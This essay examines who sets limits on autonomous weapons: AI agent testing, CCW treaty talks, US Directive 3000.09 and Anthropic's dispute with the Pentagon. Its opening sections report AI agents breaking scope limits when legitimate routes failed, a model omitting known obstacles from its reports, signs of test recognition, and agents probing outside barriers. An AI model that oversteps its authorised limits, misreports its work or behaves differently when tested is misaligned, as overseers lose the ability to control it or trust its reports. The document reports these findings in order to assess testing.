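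One remedy is to make tests harder to tell from real work, and to measure how well that worked. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with a simulator in place of the real tools. It then showed another model pairs of records, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. That model wrongly picked the simulated record 42.6 percent of the time, fairly close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. In this replay, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's tasks and 73 of Sol's. Weapons testers could run a similar check by asking experienced drone crews to pick out simulated footage.

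OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). This supports the case for testing, since the results helped stop a release. The company cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. According to the system card, quoted by the commentator thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising tests and was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

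### What the results imply for weapons

These percentages are not error rates for munitions with a fixed target profile. If nothing in the sky matches Phalanx's settings, the system does not search for another way to achieve its purpose. It also can't detect that it is being tested, so the same sensor readings should produce the same response on the range and at sea. When such a weapon breaks a limit, the likely causes are a fault, a false position or a misleading sensor reading, and engineers can often reproduce the mistake by feeding the same readings back in.

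A drone with image-recognition software falls in between. Its software learned to recognise targets from training images, so nobody can list everything it will classify as a tank. It has no goal that would lead it to evade a rule, but it may still do better in tests than in war because a test range looks more like its training images than a ruined town does.

The lessons about testing apply to these weapons. Two competent tests can rank the same two systems in opposite orders, so an army choosing between munitions should not rely on results from one supplier's test range. A limit that planners intend but do not state will not restrain a munition, just as it did not restrain the agents. Testers should include missions with no permitted target, because AISI's agents broke their limits in exercises where the legitimate routes had failed.

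The results apply much more directly where an army puts a general-purpose model in charge of a task such as defending a network or assigning targets to a group of drones. AISI mentions cyber operations and military decision-making as areas where unintended actions could be very harmful. Defenders of such a system can fairly object that AISI ran its tests with the classifiers off, and that an army would add controls outside the model. If the model tried to break a limit in 29.2 percent of missions and an outside barrier failed in 1 percent of those missions, only about 0.3 percent of all missions would end in a breach.

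That multiplication assumes that the barrier's failures are independent of what the model is trying to do. A capable agent may search for the gaps, so testers have to measure the barrier while an agent is trying to get past it, and again when the agent improves. In December 2026, AISI reported the results of instructing models to break into a hardened simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Because the models had been told to break in, the test measured ability rather than obedience. It also had flaws, including a configuration error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and there were no defenders to respond. Even so, a tester who used only GPT-5.6 Sol would have recorded no breaches of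 a barrier that that model's successor could break.

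## Who sets the limits: treaty talks, military directives and suppliers

Before engineers can test whether a munition stays inside square D-14, someone with the authority has to set that boundary. States can agree on limits in a treaty, a defence ministry can impose them on its own forces, and a company can write them into its supply terms. In 2026 governments argued over treaty limits, the United States began rewriting the limits on its own forces, and a dispute over supply terms went to court.

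### The experts' text of September 2026

The main treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Members add a separate protocol for each kind of weapon, and a protocol binds only the states that join it. The protocol usually cited as a precedent is the 1995 one that banned blinding lasers before armies used them. That protocol had 111 members by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal.

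In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report on 4 September 2026. (The chair had stopped the clock that evening, and the meeting really ended in the early hours of the 5th.)

The report, as quoted in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), describes such a weapon as one or more weapons and technological components "operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The chair explained in a statement transcribed by the United Nations that the definition depends on what a system can do, and that the group had rejected proposals to base it on the system's purpose or main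 function. On that reading, the definition could include a ship's gun built to stop missiles, because the gun can also shoot down an aircraft with people in it.

The definition excludes attacks in which the people planning or carrying them out choose the timing and the specific target or specific group of targets. According to the chair, a particular formation counts as a specific group but a class of target does not, much as under the US directive. The definition therefore covers a munition sent to look for enemy radars but not a missile fired at one known radar.

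EJIL: Talk! criticises the phrase "operating together". Earlier drafts required components to be "functionally integrated", which excluded equipment such as a weather station that sends data to a missile battery, since the battery can fire without it. Under the new phrase, a loose network of sensors and computers might count as part of the weapon, and its components could change from one attack to the next. The chair said the meaning had not changed. If it has, some states might have to carry out legal reviews of equipment not normally considered a weapon, and it would be harder to say which part of the network should hold the limit on area or time.

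### What the text asks of states

The text would prohibit little that isn't already illegal. It restricts weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, but the experts could not agree on any further ban. Before the last session, the ICRC (2026) asked them in a working paper to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and to limit the rest to targets that are military objectives by nature. Neither proposal appears in the adopted text. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC later complained that the text also left out a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons, despite wide support for one.

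The text has more to offer on regulation. States should:

- keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command;
- suitably limit the types of target, the duration, the geographical area and the scale of the operation;
- make it possible, where feasible, to stop or disable the weapon;
- guard against biased data and against operators who trust the machine too much.

It also says that responsibility for using a weapon cannot pass to a machine.

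The text requires "control and human judgment" to ensure that a weapon's use complies with the law. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, presented the report to a preparatory meeting (United Nations, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*). He said the text also specifies how people exercise this control, and that its measures for reducing risk are based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects.

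That requirement is weaker than the one in the 2025 draft, under which effects had to be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The current text drops all four words. A commander can understand that a munition is unreliable near farm machinery and still launch it there. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists other cuts. The text no longer mentions ethical considerations or the design and development of weapons, and it refers only to humanitarian law where earlier drafts referred to international law in general. This change leaves out human rights law, which governs most police use of force.

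IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* cites a Washington Post report that the text also lost a requirement that people review military targets identified by AI before an attack. The Post relied on documents and on three people familiar with the closed session, in which American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text. Neither government answered the Post's questions. Human Rights Watch also blames the two countries. It campaigns for a treaty, but Austria's delegate gave the preparatory meeting a similar account, saying that a few delegations, without naming them, had brought fundamental changes at the last minute.

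The conditions on which Türkiye joined the consensus show how little the text may commit a state to. Its delegate said that "must" in the text only reflects obligations each state already has, and that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not mean constant direct control. In Türkiye's view, the text also allows a system to act by itself, for example to navigate or protect itself, within mission parameters that a person has already authorised. States can therefore accept the text whether they think limits set in advance amount to human control or think someone must watch the system.

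The wording on limits is just as flexible. One army could restrict a munition to 20 square kilometres for two hours and another to 2,000 square kilometres for a week, and both could say they had set a suitable limit.

### What the Review Conference decided

The members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. They endorsed it and gave the group two more years, but did not agree to negotiate a treaty.

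The group must now write the instrument itself, again by consensus. The instrument is to set out which principles and requirements of humanitarian law apply to these weapons and how states should carry them out. The experts will also consider whether the law needs further development, and will recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether it should be a binding protocol. 日本時事新聞 compares the decision with the proposals that states had put forward, and points out that the decision does not contain the word "negotiate".

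| | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft for the members' 2027 meeting | 25 in 2027 |
| Another proposal before the conference | A new protocol | Draft for the 2028 meeting | 15 a year |
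| The decision | An instrument whose legal nature is still open | Report to the 2028 meeting | 10 a year |

Supporters of a treaty got an earlier date than the United States wanted, and the United States avoided committing to binding rules. The group's next session starts on 1 March 2027.

Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called the result a "significant achievement" and said that the way to a binding instrument was still open. It also reports that the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both views have some merit. The experts will be drafting an instrument for the first time, but the states that objected to a treaty in November can object again in 2028, and the conference could not agree on its agenda and rules of procedure.

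### Is existing law enough?

Support for a treaty grew quickly during 2026. In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations, 70 of them members of the convention. Stop Killer Robots counted 98 by the middle of the November conference, as reported in its *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. In October a committee of the UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on the convention's members to move to negotiating an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. The vote doesn't show that all 163 states support a binding treaty, because a state can vote for negotiating an instrument and still want a voluntary one.

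Austria argues that without common rules each country will interpret the law in its own way, and that more discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting that humanitarian law already applies in full to weapons that use AI, and that Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. Russia accepts that human control matters but wants each state to choose the form of that control. In a paper for the conference, the United States also said no one had shown a need for new legal limits. It argued that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when armies use them properly. It also said that states can put a voluntary document into practice at once and revise it as technology changes.

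Both sides agree that humanitarian law applies, but they disagree over whether its general rules are sufficient. The strike in Zaporizhzhia is a fair test. Under existing law, the operators could claim that military use had made that particular petrol station a lawful target, and they hold most of the information needed to judge that claim. The claim would be no defence under a treaty that included the ICRC's limit to military objectives by nature, and investigators could check the drone's target list in the wreckage.

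Opponents can reply that a state prepared to bomb a petrol station would also ignore a treaty, or never join it. Japan argued in a 2024 submission to the UN that effective rules need the participation of the countries with the most advanced technology. A protocol without Russia, China and the United States would restrain only its members, some of which face those countries' weapons. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) also names India among the leading opponents, citing a group that funds work on the issue.

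This objection is a good reason not to expect much from a treaty soon. It is a weaker reason to prefer a voluntary document, because a state that refuses a binding limit has no stronger reason to respect a voluntary one when a war is going badly. A treaty would at least bind the hundred or so countries that want it, several of which buy or make weapons.

### Directive 3000.09

Until a treaty exists, the most detailed limits are the ones governments impose on their own forces. The US Department of Defense's directive requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a person to approve each attack or watch the weapon, and it does not ban any type of autonomous weapon outright.

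The directive's main safeguard is that senior officials review a weapon before formal development begins and again before the armed forces field it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment for the second.

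At the first review, the officials must be satisfied that the design allows for appropriate human judgement and that the weapon will stay within the time and area its users intended. They also check its protection against failures and tampering, the test plan and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, they need adequate training and tactics, controls that trained operators can readily understand, a full legal review, and evidence that the tests succeeded.

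A munition like Harpy would have to pass both reviews. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and supervised weapons, such as the Phalanx gun, that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks by objects such as missiles. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, when there is an urgent military need.

The directive's limits are therefore mostly procedural. It specifies who must be convinced and on what subjects, and leaves numerical limits to the people who design and use each weapon. This suits a rule that covers torpedoes as well as drones. But outsiders cannot tell from the directive whether the department would approve a munition that searches for three hours or three days, and the department does not normally publish its decisions.

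President Trump ordered an update of the directive in June 2026, and the department had not released a new version by late September, according to IANS. The government can make such a change by itself. A 2023 law requires the secretary of defense to tell the defence committees of Congress about changes within 30 days, but not to get their consent.

British policy sounds stricter, but it still allows human control to take the form of limits set in advance. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, a 2022 policy paper, the Ministry of Defence wrote that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. The ministry requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which it explains could mean supervising a system in real time or setting its operating parameters. Under the second option, a British commander could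 in principle launch a munition that nobody can recall and still comply.

The two policies may therefore permit much the same weapons. The British paper is more open about what can count as human control, while the American directive is clearer about which officials must approve a weapon. Japan, whose position resembles the British one, told the UN in 2024 that it did not intend to develop lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement. This leaves open how much involvement is enough.

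### Anthropic and the US Department of Defense

A directive binds the armed forces, but their suppliers can also set limits. Anthropic, which makes the general-purpose language model Claude, signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with the US Department of Defense in July 2025, and the department came to use Claude on its classified networks. Anthropic refused to allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of people inside the United States or for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no person involved.

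In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Officials said they did not want either use that Anthropic had excluded, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. They objected to a company dictating how the armed forces make operational decisions, and held that the law and the department's own policies were the proper restraints.

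Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the demand on 26 February. He accepted that the government, not private companies, makes military decisions. He argued that today's models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons and that selling a model for that purpose would endanger soldiers and civilians, but he did not claim that such weapons would always be wrong. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with AI. Agencies can buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can assemble them into a picture of almost anyone's life.

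The next day Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Department of Defense six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage or spy on American systems. The label threatened Anthropic's business with other defence contractors as well as with the department.

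Anthropic sued in March, and on 26 March a federal judge in California provisionally blocked the measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another statute, so that designation stayed in force while the court considered the case. Neither court was deciding whether the company's two limits were good, and the California ruling did not oblige the department to keep buying Claude.

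OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Trump's order. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said the contract barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Critics pointed out that this ties the limit to the department's own rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to those rules as they stood when it signed, so relaxing them later would not weaken the limit. Even so, the 2023 directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its reviews, so OpenAI's limit forbids less than the one Anthropic had asked for.

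Neither company's limit covered what became the best-known military use of such a model. The Washington Post reported that the US military used Anthropic's chatbot to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran, according to IANS. If people approved those targets, the weapons were not fully autonomous in Anthropic's sense. But at nearly 42 targets an hour, an officer may do little more than accept what the software recommends. Anthropic's limit applied to a type of weapon, so it left out much of the danger that Wood describes in decision-support software.

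### Should a company limit a state's use of force?

One argument for letting suppliers set limits is that a model's developer has usually seen more of its failures than the customer has. If its engineers have seen the model mistake a forbidden target for an approved one, they have good reason to refuse to connect it to a weapon. A company is also normally free to decline a sale, and its staff remain responsible for foreseeable harm even when the customer is a government.

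Critics object mainly that nobody elected the company, so voters cannot remove its chief executive as they can a government that uses force badly. If each supplier imposed its own moral views, one of an army's programs might refuse to plan night attacks and another might refuse to operate near a border. A company could also tighten its terms during a war or interpret them to suit its other customers.

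It matters a great deal whether a supplier sets its limits in advance or decides them during operations. An army that knows before it signs that a model may not select targets by itself can plan around this, as it plans around a missile's range, or it can buy or build another product. A supplier that reserves the right to judge each mission, or that can switch off the software remotely, has taken over part of the army's command. The critics are right about that kind of control, but Anthropic's two exceptions did not work that way, since they excluded whole categories of use in advance.

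A company's limit protects hardly anyone if the army can turn to a competitor, so it works only if every capable supplier refuses. But then a few companies have effectively made national policy, which makes the democratic objection harder to answer. Defenders of such limits can reply that a legislature could still fund a public alternative or compel supply through an openly debated law, and that the companies' refusal would have forced that debate. This is a reasonable answer in a country with a functioning legislature, provided that the government does not simply punish companies for refusing.

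The objection also assumes that the buyer is a democracy. Few people would say that a company owes a dictator unrestricted use of its software because he is the sovereign authority. So the argument from democracy gives suppliers a reason to be more reluctant to set limits when the customer answers to voters and courts that can find out how the software is used, but it doesn't show that suppliers should never set limits. Surveillance and target selection are mostly secret, which weakens the government's claim in the two areas Anthropic picked.

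### Precision, enforcement and consent

None of the three authorities has yet produced a limit as precise as "square D-14 until three in the morning". The experts' text calls for suitable limits on area and duration, the directive requires the weapon to stay within the area and time its users intended, and Anthropic's exclusion depended on what counts as "fully" autonomous. The directive comes closest in practice, because officials apply it to one weapon at a time with test results available. A supplier could be more precise because it can build a limit into the product, but it rarely knows the mission well enough to choose the right one.

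A ministry also has the best means of enforcement because it can withhold approval, dismiss an officer or take a weapon out of service. But it polices itself, so the same officials who enforce a limit may waive or rewrite it under pressure. The reported talks in Ukraine about relaxing the country's ban on full autonomy are an example.

A supplier can end a contract or have its model refuse certain requests, but it may be unable to see how a customer uses the model on a classified network. The events of February also showed how much a government can do to a company that insists on its limits. A treaty has no police force to enforce it, so unless its members agree to inspections, they would have to rely on each other's reports and on what investigators find in wreckage. Even so, a clear breach would be easier to condemn than a failure to exercise "appropriate" judgement.

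The order changes when the criterion is democratic authority. In a democracy, a ministry answers to an elected government, although in the United States the executive branch can revise the directive alone. Congress could write the directive's main requirements into statute, which would make them harder to waive and give a company less reason to add its own. Treaties usually need a legislature's approval before they bind a state, but the consensus rule lets one government block what 163 governments have asked for.

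People's ability to consent to these limits also depends on where they live. Voters in the attacking country can influence its ministry, and perhaps its suppliers, but the people living in D-14, where the munition lands, have no vote in either. Their own government has a seat at the Geneva talks if it belongs to the convention. A treaty, which does not yet exist, is the only one of the three sources of limits in which anyone is supposed to speak for them.
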